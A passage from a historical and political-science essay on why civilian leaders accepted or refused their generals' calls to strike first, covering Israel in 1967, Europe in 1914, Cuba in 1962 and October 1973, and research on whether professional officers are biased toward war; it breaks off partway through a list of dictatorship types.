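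The fear still seems to have been real. On 26 May Rabin told the ministers there was evidence that Egypt intended to attack, according to Tablet, and Weizman privately warned Eshkol about a bombing raid on the Dimona reactor. The next day Israeli officials told Ambassador Barbour that Nasser had "crossed his Rubicon" and that they expected a surprise air attack "any moment". They said intercepted Egyptian messages confirmed this. Barbour replied that Washington had reached the opposite conclusion from equally good information, but in his telegram to the State Department he described the Israelis as "evidently sincere".

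Eshkol had worried about the Dimona reactor before his generals raised the alarm. On 21 May he told the cabinet that Egypt would probably stop Israeli shipping or bomb the reactor, and that a general attack was likely to follow. After the Egyptian MiG flights of 26 May, he asked the generals why six aircraft were not circling over Dimona day and night. According to the minutes published by the Wilson Center, they answered that this would wear the aircraft out. Either they doubted that a raid was coming or they wanted to save the planes for their own offensive. Rabin did not know whether the MiGs had only been taking photographs, though Eshkol spoke of them as filming the site.

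Gavish, who faced the Egyptian army across the border, could not tell what it intended to do either. He thought its deployment at the end of May fitted three plans: to drive towards Ashkelon and Beersheba and cut off the Negev, to wait behind its defences for an Israeli attack, or to stay in Sinai until Israel was exhausted.

### Egypt's cancelled attack

Oren argues that the Israeli warnings were correct. By his account, Egypt's leaders had authorized an attack, code-named Asad, on the port of Eilat and other targets in the Negev for 27 May. Historians usually connect the plan with Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who ran Egypt's armed forces and was Nasser's old friend and rival for power. Johnson passed Eban's warning to Moscow. The Soviet ambassador visited Nasser at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union firmly opposed any Egyptian attack. Nasser promptly cancelled the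 operation.

If this is right, Egypt had a dispute similar to Israel's, in which a political leader stopped his senior soldier from striking first. Nasser may have been the more cautious of the two, but like Eshkol he also had to consider the ally that supplied his weapons. The fact that Egypt did not attack on the morning of 27 May would not discredit the Israeli warning, because the warning itself may have prevented the attack.

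The evidence for the plan is disputed. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, found no other account in the literature of an Egyptian decision to attack. He was persuaded by the historian Roland Popp's objection that Oren's version contradicts earlier research and the accounts of some of the people who were there. Armies often draw up plans for attacks that their governments never approve, and Egypt's archives are closed, so it is hard to check how far this one went. Even if Nasser approved it, he had dropped it nine days before Israel attacked.

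### What Washington expected

American intelligence agencies doubted that Egypt would attack and were confident that Israel would win if it did. On 23 May the CIA reported that Israel could defend itself against Arab attacks on every front at once, or hold three fronts while attacking on a fourth. Two days later Israel gave Washington a Mossad estimate that described the Israeli army as badly outgunned. CIA analysts rejected it in five hours. *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005) reports that they did not believe Israel would have shown such a paper to its own leaders. They called it a probable "gambit" to obtain weapons, public commitments and approval for Israeli military action.

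Johnson had the analysis checked again. The resulting CIA report, *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* (1967), estimated that Israel would almost certainly control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first. If Egypt did, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. Johnson later recalled telling Eban that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them".

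On 3 June, Robert Ginsburgh, a White House staff member, reviewed a similar comparison, according to which Israel would drive the Egyptians back across the Suez Canal in seven to nine days. In *Who Would Win a War?*, Ginsburgh (1967) suggested that the estimate of aircraft losses was too high and that a quarter to a third was more likely.

These forecasts were less reassuring to Israelis than to Johnson. The Americans mainly wanted to know who would win, while Israel's ministers also had to consider how many people would die, and the CIA's summary gave no figure for Israeli deaths. Two or three days without control of the air could have been terrible for a small country whose cities enemy bombers could easily reach.

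Some Israelis were far more pessimistic than Rabin, their chief of staff. Barbour got the impression at the defence ministry that officials thought Israel would probably be lost if Nasser struck first. On 3 June Dayan shouted that anyone who waited for Egypt to start the war would "lose the land of Israel". Rabin, however, had told the parliamentary committee on 26 May that Israel could withstand an Egyptian attack. In 1969 he testified, according to The Forward, that he had believed the army could defeat Egypt, although he expected a longer war with more casualties.

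By June the Americans expected Israel, rather than Egypt, to attack. On 30 May the CIA's *Intelligence memorandum on the Arab-Israeli dispute* (1967) noted that Israel could strike with little or no warning. On 1 June a senior Israeli visitor hinted to CIA director Richard Helms that Israel's government could no longer put off a decision. Helms warned Johnson the next day that Israel would probably start a war soon. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), dated 3 June, described a fast-growing belief in Israel that it would face an "ultimately fatal defeat" unless it struck very soon or obtained firm Western guarantees.

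### What the generals argued in June

On 2 June, Yariv argued to the ministers against waiting. His case came from a paper his research department had finished two days earlier, "The Significance of a Standstill in the Situation for 2–3 Weeks". Besides the military losses Yariv described, the paper predicted that Israel's threats would lose credibility and that the United States would become less willing to act on Israel's behalf.

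Siman-Tov and Even read this as both an intelligence estimate and a strategic recommendation for a preemptive attack. But its argument was preventive: several weeks would pass quietly, and Israel would be worse off at the end of them.

The table shows what five officers said during the crisis. A dash means the officer does not express the belief in the extracts published by Siman-Tov and Even, by Oren, and by Tablet.

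| Officer | Egypt will attack within days | War will come sooner or later | Israel will lose if struck first | Deterrence is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yariv | 4 June: Egyptian commandos seem to be preparing to attack | 23 and 28 May: Nasser is willing to start a war | – | 23 May |
| Rabin | 26 May: there is evidence of Egyptian intent | 23 May: Israel is going to war | 26 May: no, it can withstand an attack | 23 May |
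| Weizman | 26 May: bombers may come tonight | 23 May: "total war" is close | – | – |
| Sharon | – | 28 May: Israel will have to fight anyway | – | 28 May and 2 June |
| Peled | 2 June: no, Egypt needs another 18 months | – | – | 2 June: Nasser is counting on Israel to hesitate |

Sharon made the preventive case most plainly, telling Eshkol on 28 May that Israel would suffer far more later if it put off "something that we in any case have to do now". Rabin also had a larger aim. He told the ministers on 2 June that the main objective must be a decisive blow to Nasser, which he thought would change the whole order of the Middle East.

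The warnings became more urgent on 4 June, the day of the vote. Yariv reported that Egypt now considered a clash inevitable. According to Oren, the ministers also heard that the Egyptian army was moving from defensive to offensive positions, apparently to take Eilat. Dayan said there were obvious preparations for an immediate attack. These reports may have swayed ministers who were still hesitating, but they cannot explain Dayan's choice of date, because two days earlier he had already proposed attacking on 5 June.

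The reports may also have been wrong. Kurtulus cites a declassified CIA appraisal that Egypt's positions in Sinai were defensive, and notes that Egypt's best armoured division was stationed behind the Mitla and Giddi passes, well back from the border. After the war Yariv said it was still unclear whether Egypt had intended from the start to seek a confrontation.

### What Rabin, Peled and Begin said later

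Critics of the war often quote three Israelis who seemed to admit that Egypt had posed no threat. One of them, Rabin, told *Le Monde* in February 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war. He said that the two divisions Egypt sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive, and that both sides knew it. He was describing the start of the crisis, and by 26 May the CIA counted the equivalent of about five Egyptian divisions there, so the remark does not show what he thought in June. It is consistent with his testimony in 1969 that, if asked in early May, he would have doubted that war would come on 5 June.

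In 1972 Matti Peled called the idea that Israel had been fighting for its physical existence a bluff invented after the war. This was consistent with what he had told ministers on 2 June 1967, that Egypt was not ready to fight. But he was wrong that the fear was invented later, because the CIA had reported it two days before the war. Weizman replied to Peled that Israel had not faced destruction but that the attack was still justified. This was a defence of preventive war, which was surprising because Weizman had warned of bombers over Dimona.

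The best-known statement is Begin's, from a speech he gave as prime minister at Israel's National Defense College on 8 August 1982. He said that Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove Nasser had really been about to attack, and added, "We must be honest with ourselves. We decided to attack him." *Excerpts from Begin Speech at National* (2018) reprints newspaper extracts from the speech.

Begin was defending his invasion of Lebanon, which many Israelis condemned as unnecessary. He cited Israel's wars of 1956 and 1967 as respectable precedents. He also argued that Israel had lost far more lives in wars of necessity, and that France could have prevented the Second World War by attacking Germany in 1936. He therefore had a political reason to stress that Israel had a choice in 1967. But he had sat in the cabinet that voted for war, and in the same speech he called the 1967 war "a war of self-defense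 in the noblest sense of the term". He was saying that Israel had acted without proof of an Egyptian attack, which is a weaker claim than that it knew no attack was coming.

### Oren and his critics

Oren finds no sign in the Israeli documents that leaders wanted war to seize territory or distract voters from a recession. He describes a government desperate to avoid fighting, which tried every diplomatic option first. This is persuasive about Eshkol and Eban, but less useful for judging how soon the generals expected Egypt to attack, because a reluctant government can still go to war for preventive reasons.

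Popp calls Israel's attack a war of choice and relies heavily on American figures. According to a CIA memorandum he cites, Israel had 256 operational fighters against 222 on the Arab side, and 280,000 soldiers against 117,000 Arab troops near its borders. Oren counts some 465,000 Arab soldiers and 810 aircraft. Much of the gap arises because Popp's figures cover forces ready near the front, while Oren's are much larger Arab totals. Popp's figures are the better guide to the forces that could have attacked Israel in the first days. But figures on military strength cannot show what Israeli commanders feared.

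Tom Segev's *1967* (2007) puts more weight on the mood of the country. He thinks recession, gloom and memories of the Holocaust made Israelis panic more than the Arab armies' strength justified. This helps explain the pressure on Eshkol, though officers such as Peled and Sharon sounded confident rather than frightened. Guy Laron blames ambitious generals on several sides, which explains Peled and Sharon better than it explains Rabin.

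In a 1988 essay quoted by Oren, Avi Shlaim said Israel tried and failed to bring Nasser down through military pressure in 1956 and 1967. Rabin's wish for a decisive blow gives that view some support. But in *The Iron Wall* (2000), Shlaim described the 1967 war as a defensive war that neither side had wanted.

Karsh (2017), in *An Inevitable Conflict*, defends Israel on other grounds, arguing that Arab rejection of a Jewish state had made another all-out war "a foregone conclusion". If he is right, Israel had good reason to expect a war at some point, but this does not show that Egypt was about to start one in June.

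### Preemptive or preventive?

In *The Six-Day War and Israeli Self-Defense*, Quigley uses declassified documents to question Israel's legal claim of preemptive self-defence. On the morning of 5 June, Israel said that Egypt had fired first, but the CIA soon concluded that this was untrue.

Kurtulus proposes a test that does not depend on knowing what leaders believed. He thinks a war can be preemptive only if both sides are on high alert in an acute crisis, have roughly equal power to attack, and each have offensive weapons that the other could destroy. He finds high alert and rough equality in 1967, but argues that the crisis had eased after 23 May and that Israel's aircraft were safe in concrete shelters.

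Both of his objections have problems. He assumes that Israel had finished its shelters, but the CIA thought Israel might lose half its air force in an Egyptian first strike. And some of the signs that the crisis was easing were Israeli deceptions. On 3 June Dayan told reporters that it was too late for a spontaneous military response to the blockade and too early to judge diplomacy. This may have calmed Egypt, but it could not have calmed the Israelis planning the attack. The test also leaves out what leaders believed. Kurtulus would call a war "unintentional" if it began with a mistaken fear of attack, although the leaders who order such a war have the same motive as those whose fear is correct.

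His evidence about Israeli planning is stronger. During the crisis the government prepared to seize the Gaza Strip and trade it for the reopening of the straits. On 23 May Rabin proposed a larger version of the plan, which would begin with an air strike and include an advance into western Sinai. A government that expected a massive attack within days is unlikely to have planned to seize territory in order to trade it.

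The attack of 5 June was more preventive than preemptive. Israel waited during the days when its commanders most feared an Egyptian strike. It attacked after military intelligence had argued that even a few quiet weeks would leave Israel worse off, and after Dayan had picked a date without the reports of 4 June. The attack was also partly preemptive, because those reports reached ministers before they voted and nobody could rule out an Egyptian raid on the airfields.

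The 1967 war was an unusual preventive war because Israel's generals were thinking only weeks ahead. Germany's generals in 1914 feared what Russia would become in two or three years, while Israel's feared what Egypt would have in Sinai by the end of June. The Israeli generals thought each day without an attack strengthened their case for striking first. Such days would have weakened a case based on an imminent attack, but the two arguments are easy to confuse because the generals were looking only weeks ahead.

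## Why did military pressure work in some crises and fail in others?

Civilians who had resisted a first strike usually gave way after events abroad removed their main political reason for waiting, and seldom because officers had improved their military case. Two other crises fit this pattern, with leaders refusing to strike while they still had strong political reasons not to. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba although the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to bomb it. On 6 October 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, turned down a preemptive strike hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

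### The four capitals side by side

| | Vienna, 1914 | St Petersburg, 1914 | Berlin, 1914 | Israel, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | The emperor, with Hungary's agreement | The Tsar | The Kaiser, with the chancellor's signature | The cabinet, by vote |
| **Source of military estimates** | Conrad and his staff | The general staff | The general staff | Military intelligence and the general staff |
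| **Claimed cost of delay** | Worsening odds each year. Nobody could check this. | Partial mobilization would wreck a later general one. Only staff officers could check this. | A position growing worse by the day, with no figures. | More deaths and less chance of controlling the air, with no figure per day. |
| **Other expert advice** | Almost none | Almost none on railways and reservists | Falkenhayn, another general, who sometimes thought there was time | The Mossad, former generals in the cabinet, American estimates |
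| **Influential civilian support** | Berchtold, from July 1914 | Sazonov, from 28 July, and Krivoshein | Jagow accepted the long-term forecast, but Bethmann would not mobilize before Russia | Allon and Galili, then Dayan |

Officers supplied the estimates in all four capitals, and none told his government how much harm one more day's delay would do. This helps explain why leaders found the warnings hard to dismiss, but not why a leader refused on one day and agreed on another.

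Legal authority varied much more, and it mainly affected how quickly leaders decided. In St Petersburg only the Tsar had to change his mind, and he did so in an afternoon. Israel's generals had Eshkol's agreement by the night of 27 May, but the country waited another week because his cabinet was divided. Tisza delayed Vienna's decision for a week almost alone. When several people must agree, officers have to wait for the most reluctant of them, which gives diplomacy more time.

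Israel's ministers also had the best advice from outside the military, but by June the news about Jordan and the convoy had strengthened the case for war, as had the report from the head of the Mossad. That advice made the ministers less dependent on the generals but no less willing to go to war.

The most useful comparisons are within each capital, because the laws and most of the officers' arguments stayed the same while the leaders' answers changed. Vienna refused Conrad before the archduke was murdered and Germany promised its support, and agreed afterward. Bethmann agreed to mobilize after Russia had mobilized. The Tsar's change of mind is harder to explain by events, because he consented only a few hours after refusing. By then he had read an offensive telegram from the Kaiser, but the main difference was that Sazonov had come to see him.

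### Which number the officers tried to change

Under the rule for striking first, a state attacks if p, the chance of an enemy attack, exceeds (W − F) / (W − S), where W is the value of continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first.

Conrad wanted to convince his ministers that Austria-Hungary would fight on worse terms if war came later. Yanushkevich's staff also concentrated on the danger of waiting, warning that Germany might attack while Russia was only half mobilized. Moltke told Bethmann that the value of striking first was shrinking daily, but most of his memorandum was about the likelihood of war, and he described a European war as almost unavoidable. Israel's generals said that the value of striking first was falling as Egypt dug in, and for a few days in late May they also gave a higher estimate of the likelihood of war.

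The officers had less control over W. Conrad and Sharon both described peace as a slow decline, but ministers formed their own opinions about that. A change in W can shift the threshold considerably. With W at 0, F at −40 and S at −100, the threshold is 40 per cent. If a leader decides that peace now means living with a closed strait and lowers W to −20, the threshold falls to 20 / 80, or 25 per cent, even though the generals' estimates have not changed.

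Something like this probably happened in Israel when Foreign Minister Eban gave up on the convoy, and in Vienna when Berchtold stopped believing in a tolerable peace with Serbia. Sazonov instead raised the Tsar's estimate of the likelihood of war, by telling him that Germany had made it almost inevitable. A civilian could make each of these political judgments without the general staff.

### Cuba, October 1962

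After an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs favoured attacking whether or not the missiles were ready to fire. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, they preferred doing nothing to bombing only the medium-range missiles. They also wanted to hit Cuba's aircraft and other military targets. By 19 October they had agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, but they disagreed about an invasion.

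Kennedy met the military chiefs that morning and secretly recorded the conversation. Naftali and Zelikow (2001) transcribe it in *The Presidential Recordings*. Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, said that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. He thought the United States would then "drift into a war under conditions that we don't like", and called the blockade almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The navy chief, George Anderson, expected far more American casualties if the attack came later.

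Kennedy largely accepted that delay was dangerous. The next day he agreed that the threat was growing daily, and he expected about fifty missiles to be ready by mid-December. But he thought bombing Cuba was already a terrible option, because the Soviet Union would probably seize West Berlin and he could respond only with nuclear weapons. LeMay replied that the Soviets would not retaliate if America stood firm, but this was a political forecast, and Kennedy was at least as well placed to make one.

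The president also doubted that the missiles made S much worse, because the Soviet Union could already kill 80 million Americans or more. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, partly agreed. He pointed out that the country had lived for months under a much greater threat from Russia without attacking it, although he also thought waiting would require larger forces later.

Kennedy was better able to check his officers' claims than anyone in 1914. JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) records the main debate, on 20 October. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles in Cuba before the Soviets camouflaged them. Robert McNamara, the civilian defence secretary, answered that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. He also warned that a strike would kill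 several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion.

The next morning Kennedy questioned Walter Sweeney, the general who had planned the strike. Taylor told the president that at best it would destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the Americans had found only about 30 of an assumed 48. Taylor's best case would therefore have destroyed about 27 missiles, little more than half of the assumed total, and left about 21. Some of those would have been unusable, because the Americans knew the sites of 36 of about 40 launchers.

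LeMay's warning about the woods was wrong. Naftali and Zelikow note that the mobile missiles and their equipment were far too large to move into dense forest, but officials took a few more days to realize this. Kennedy could not yet refute the warning, so he needed a reason for refusing that would hold even if LeMay was right.

Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and told the military to prepare an air strike in case it failed. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, Taylor tells the other chiefs that this was "not one of our better days". Kennedy had said he knew the chiefs were unhappy but trusted them to support him, and Taylor had promised they would.

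The chiefs obeyed but kept pressing for an attack. On 27 October they proposed air strikes and an invasion, and the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, teased Taylor, "Well, I'm surprised!" At nine the next morning, LeMay wanted to see the president because Monday would be the last chance to attack before the missiles were fully operational. About half an hour later, according to notes published by the National Security Archive, a news ticker reported word from Moscow Radio that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would withdraw the missiles.

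Refusing the strike gave the Soviets time to prepare more of their missiles in Cuba. Sixteen were operational on 20 October, and by the 28th the army's experts thought every medium-range site was operational. To get the missiles removed without a strike, Kennedy was also considering a settlement in which he would promise not to invade Cuba and would trade away American Jupiter missiles.

Not invading Cuba avoided much greater losses. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports an American estimate of 18,500 casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, even without nuclear explosions. The Soviets also had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons on the island that the Americans never identified. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, think an invasion would most likely have led the Soviets to use them against the landing forces and the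 American base at Guantánamo. Kennedy did not know about these weapons. He rightly feared nuclear escalation, but he expected it to begin in Berlin.

### Israel, 6 October 1973

Golda Meir's military secretary woke her before four in the morning with a warning from the Mossad. The Mossad's source, Ashraf Marwan, said that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reports that he put the chance at 99 per cent.

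At 8.05 the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked Meir for permission to call up about 200,000 reservists and launch a preemptive air strike. He said the air force could destroy Syria's aircraft at noon, which would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives", according to Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Moshe Dayan, still defence minister, had proposed the date for attacking Egypt in 1967. This time he opposed striking even five minutes before the enemy did, and wanted to call up only 50,000 to 60,000 men.

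Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves but refused the strike. "Very tempting, but this is not 1967," she said, adding that other countries would not believe Israel. Elazar thought they would blame Israel anyway, and preferred to be blamed and win.

When p is 99 per cent, waiting is worth almost exactly S, so a leader should strike unless striking first looks nearly as bad as being struck. Meir apparently thought it did, because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had advised Israel's ambassadors that Israel must never appear to have started a war. Israel had also held Sinai and the Golan Heights since 1967, and Tsoref explains in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that Dayan and the other ministers thought the world would no longer excuse a first strike by a country with such wide borders.

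The military had also made S look tolerable. For years, Tsoref writes, Israel's security chiefs had led Meir to believe that they could hold back the Arab armies in any situation. Elazar was now asking her to take a political risk to avoid a danger they had taught her to discount. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* finds that Elazar and Dayan had both underestimated how much the regular army would struggle before the reserves arrived. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, further weakened Elazar's case by doubting there would be a war at all.

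Washington did not simply veto the strike. At 10.15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not attack first. Kissinger told President Nixon that day, in *Report to the President* (1973), that he first heard of the danger at six in the morning in New York, about noon in Israel. Meir already knew his views, but his warnings that day came after her promise. Blanga's *Adjusting Sights* adds that Israel had promised restraint on 5 October. Mosaic's *Israel Won the Yom Kippur War* (2023) suggests that Meir might have decided against a strike even with American permission, because the weather was poor, the army was still mobilizing and the Arabs might have been bluffing.

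Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than ministers expected. By the morning of 9 October Israel had lost 49 aircraft and 500 tanks. Nobody can say how many of them a first strike would have saved. The plan Elazar described on the morning of the attack concentrated on Syria, so it would have done little to stop the Egyptians crossing the Suez Canal. On 7 October, when the fighting was going badly, Meir regretted her decision not to strike first and said that next time "we have to ignore the world and let the army start".

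Meir's restraint may have made it easier for Nixon to help, but it did not bring weapons quickly. On the first night of the war, her deputy, Yigal Allon, reminded Kissinger that Israel had held back for political reasons. Nixon agreed on 9 October to replace Israel's losses, but the American airlift did not begin until the 13th. *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*, from the Israel State Archives, reports that Elazar warned on the 12th that the air force would soon have too few aircraft for its missions. Tsoref believes Washington then moved faster mainly because of the Soviet airlift to the Arab armies and the poor prospects for a ceasefire.

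### Did the officers need a civilian ally?

Sazonov's success with the Tsar suggests that military pressure works when a senior civilian takes up the military's case. This idea can be checked against the main requests.

| Request | Civilian support | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conrad: war with Serbia, 1908–09 | Aehrenthal opposed it | No |
| Conrad: war with Serbia, July 1914 | Berchtold | Yes, after an ultimatum |
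| Russian generals: general mobilization, midday on 30 July | Sazonov, but the Tsar had not yet heard him | No |
| The same request, that afternoon | Sazonov, in person | Yes |
| German generals: mobilization, 29–30 July | Bethmann resisted | Not yet |
| Israel's general staff: attack Egypt, 23–28 May | Allon and Galili, later Eshkol | No |
| The same request, 2–4 June | Dayan, Eban and Eshkol | Yes |
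| Joint Chiefs: bomb Cuba, 20 October | Bundy, and partly Dillon | No |
| Elazar: preemptive strike | None at the meeting | No |
| Elazar: large call-up | Dayan at first opposed it | Yes |

Cuba is the clearest counterexample. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was a civilian with easy access to the president, and he presented the plan for an air strike himself, but his support was not enough. Robert Kennedy told the meeting that the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, and the CIA director, John McCone, supported the plan with minor changes. Their support looks weaker in the minutes, since McCone opposed an immediate strike and both men discussed allowing 72 hours after the start of a blockade.

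In late May 1967 Israel's generals had the support of Prime Minister Levi Eshkol, but Israel did not go to war then because he could not or would not act without his cabinet.

Elazar's call-up is the opposite kind of counterexample, because he got most of what he wanted even though the defence minister at first opposed it. But mobilizing was a much smaller step than attacking, and Meir could agree to it without giving up the political advantage she hoped to gain by not striking first. Kennedy did something similar when he ordered preparations for a strike. Germany's leaders could not compromise in this way in 1914, because their army had to attack soon after it mobilized.

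The idea also has a logical weakness. If a civilian has to give the order, every successful request ends up with at least one civilian supporter. An ally can count as a cause only if he adopted the officers' case before the leader did and changed the leader's mind. Sazonov comes closest to meeting this test, but he was asking the Tsar to restore an order that the Tsar had approved the day before.

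The cases fit a narrower explanation somewhat better, which is that officers succeed when their most important civilian opponents give up. Sazonov, Tisza and Eban all held out for days before changing their minds. In 1962 the opponents did not yield. Taylor told the other chiefs that McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had cast the decisive votes. An opponent who changes his mind may be more persuasive than a long-standing supporter such as Allon because his colleagues know he looked for another way out. But his colleagues may also be reacting to the same news he is, rather than to his change of mind.

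### Six crises and five explanations

Many explanations will fit just six crises, since the five features in the first table could combine in 32 ways even if each had only two possible values. Testing the idea about opponents giving up would also require other crises, because the idea comes from the same ones that seem to support it.

The cases are not independent either, because Meir, Dayan, Allon and Galili had all taken part in Israeli politics in 1967 and judged the risks of 1973 partly by what had happened then. Kennedy faced a nuclear-armed opponent, which gave him a reason for caution that nobody had in 1914. All six crises are also famous and unusually well documented. A general who dropped his request after one conversation with a minister would have left much less evidence, and historians would have had little reason to look for it.

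A few cases can still rule out some strong claims. Cuba shows that having a well-placed civilian ally does not guarantee success, and the Tsar's refusal at midday on 30 July shows that generals could fail even with an autocrat who could decide alone. A government cannot use either case to estimate how likely its own officers are to succeed.

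## Are professional militaries biased toward striking first?

Professional officers are probably no more eager for war than civilians, but they tend to overrate the advantage of moving first. They press for an attack mainly when they expect war anyway and think waiting will put them at a serious disadvantage. They are more likely to hold back when they expect a long war their forces may not be able to sustain. This answer is tentative because most of the statistical research covers generals and former soldiers who rule countries, and much less covers generals who advise civilians.

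### Why officers might be cautious

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described the professional officer as a pessimist who sees threats everywhere but wants to meet them with weapons and preparation, and accepts war only as a last resort. "The military man rarely favors war," Huntington wrote. Horowitz and Stam (2012) explain in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* that Huntington traced this caution to officers' habit of judging other states by what they can do instead of what they intend.

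The sociologist Morris Janowitz reached a similar view in 1960. Soldiers die in wars, a defeat can end a commander's career, and officers often think civilians underestimate the harm that fighting does. One of the officers he surveyed attributed the military's caution to "intimate knowledge of the horrors of modern warfare".

In a crisis, judging an enemy by its capabilities rather than its intentions can lead officers to favor striking first. In peacetime, an officer who judges this way asks for a bigger army. Once the enemy has moved its army to the border, the same officer has to assume that it may attack, and striking first can look like the careful choice. Rabin took this approach in May 1967, and within days his generals were urging an attack. Huntington thought that Germany's generals before the First World War usually viewed war as a last resort, but that is hard to reconcile with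 Moltke's advice to the Kaiser in 1912.

### Why they might prefer to attack

An older school of critics thought soldiers wanted war for selfish reasons. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that officers favour war because armies grow in wartime, which leads to more promotions. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, finds no evidence that armies gain from war as organizations, or that they think they do. He cites a Tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies".

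Van Evera thinks armies want civilians to fund military force but not to use it. They compete for money and independence by stressing how hostile other states are, how easy conquest is and how much a country gains by moving first. Politicians who believe these claims may start a war that the army never asked for. Officers may also come to believe their own arguments after repeating them for years, which Van Evera calls "blowback". As evidence that militaries seek money, he cites a 1971 study that found the US military had asked for 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War.

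In 1984, Barry Posen and Jack Snyder explained why armies like offensive plans. An attacking army can fight the battle it has rehearsed, while a defender has to react to the attacker's plan. Offensive plans also justify larger forces and give civilians less room to interfere. Scott Sagan extended this reasoning to preventive war in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994). Officers spend their careers preparing for war, so they come to see it as likely in the long run, and if war is bound to come, it may be better to fight it early. Their training also teaches them to value a decisive military victory more than the goodwill of allies or the chances of a settlement.

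Horowitz and Stam point out that officers who prefer offensive plans don't necessarily want to start wars. An officer can plan to attack as soon as war begins and still hope that it never does. But an offensive plan makes delay riskier once a crisis has started, as Germany's did in 1914. An officer who did not want war in June may then demand it in July because his plan will not work if the enemy gets ready first.

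### American officers and the Soviet bomb

Sagan's best evidence comes from the United States after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The United States still had a large lead in nuclear weapons, but the lead was clearly going to shrink. In September 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if he got the order. The air force suspended him. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious danger. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

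The officers argued much as Germany's generals had about Russia's growth. But the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly to the study group's idea. In a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, the air force would have done most of the fighting and the army much less. Van Evera finds that each service tends to hold opinions that favour its own budget, and reports that in the late 1950s air force intelligence believed the Soviet lead in missiles was larger than the army and navy did. Ridgway may simply have had better judgment, but his position also suited the army's interests.

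Some civilians agreed with Anderson. A week before his interview, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel others to cooperate for peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech. President Eisenhower, a former general, also rejected preventive war. The early Cold War shows that some senior officers supported preventive war, but it is weaker evidence that officers favored it more than civilians did.

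In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts more directly compared the advice of American officers with that of civilian officials in the same crises. Horowitz and Stam reanalysed his list, leaving out field commanders, and found that senior officers were no more likely than civilians to support sending troops or going to war, but were more likely to support escalation once a war had begun. Van Evera reads the same record the same way, and adds that American military advice has grown more cautious relative to civilian thinking since 1972.

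Brookings' *Do our generals and admirals like war too much?* was written after President Trump accused military leaders in 2020 of wanting endless wars. It describes Douglas MacArthur and Curtis LeMay as exceptions from an earlier time, and cites Colin Powell, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs opposed intervening in Bosnia because nobody had a convincing plan.

### A rough international tally

Nobody has surveyed what officers advised before every modern war. Van Evera offers what he calls "back-of-the-envelope accounting".

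| Officers pressed for war | Officers urged restraint |
|---|---|
| Prussia and Germany, repeatedly from 1862 to 1914 | Germany under Hitler |
| Austria-Hungary, 1906–14 | Finland, 1939 (Mannerheim) |
| Russia, 1912 and 1914 | Italy, 1940 (Badoglio) |
| Japan, repeatedly from 1894 to 1941 | Soviet Union, before invading Afghanistan |
| Israel, 1956 and 1967 | |
| Egypt and Jordan, 1967 | |

Van Evera discounts most of the longer, left-hand column. He argues that in Germany, Japan and the other countries involved in 1914, the army had spent years shaping how the whole society thought about war and had probably come to believe its own message. He sets those countries aside and finds that officers and civilians elsewhere thought alike.

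Van Evera's decision to set some countries aside is reasonable if the question is whether soldiering by itself makes people want war. It is less helpful to a prime minister, who has to deal with his generals whether they always favored war or talked themselves into it. The excluded countries also took part in the two largest wars of the twentieth century. Huntington did his own survey and concluded that officers were more peaceful than civilians, but Van Evera notes that neither man's count is complete.

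### States that soldiers govern

The statistical studies avoid hand-picked cases by looking at all states over many years. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, tested whether officers are cautious by nature or only because civilians supervise them. A general has good reason to advise against an attack if the government can punish him when it fails. Sechser found that states with strong civilian control were less likely on average to start military action, and that states under military government were significantly more likely to start conflicts. He therefore doubts that armies without civilian oversight would be as careful as American officers often are.

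Later studies divided dictatorships more finely. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks asked who could punish a dictator for a bad war, and what those people thought of force. Her four types are usually known by short names:

- **Machine:** a civilian ruler who answers to a party elite.
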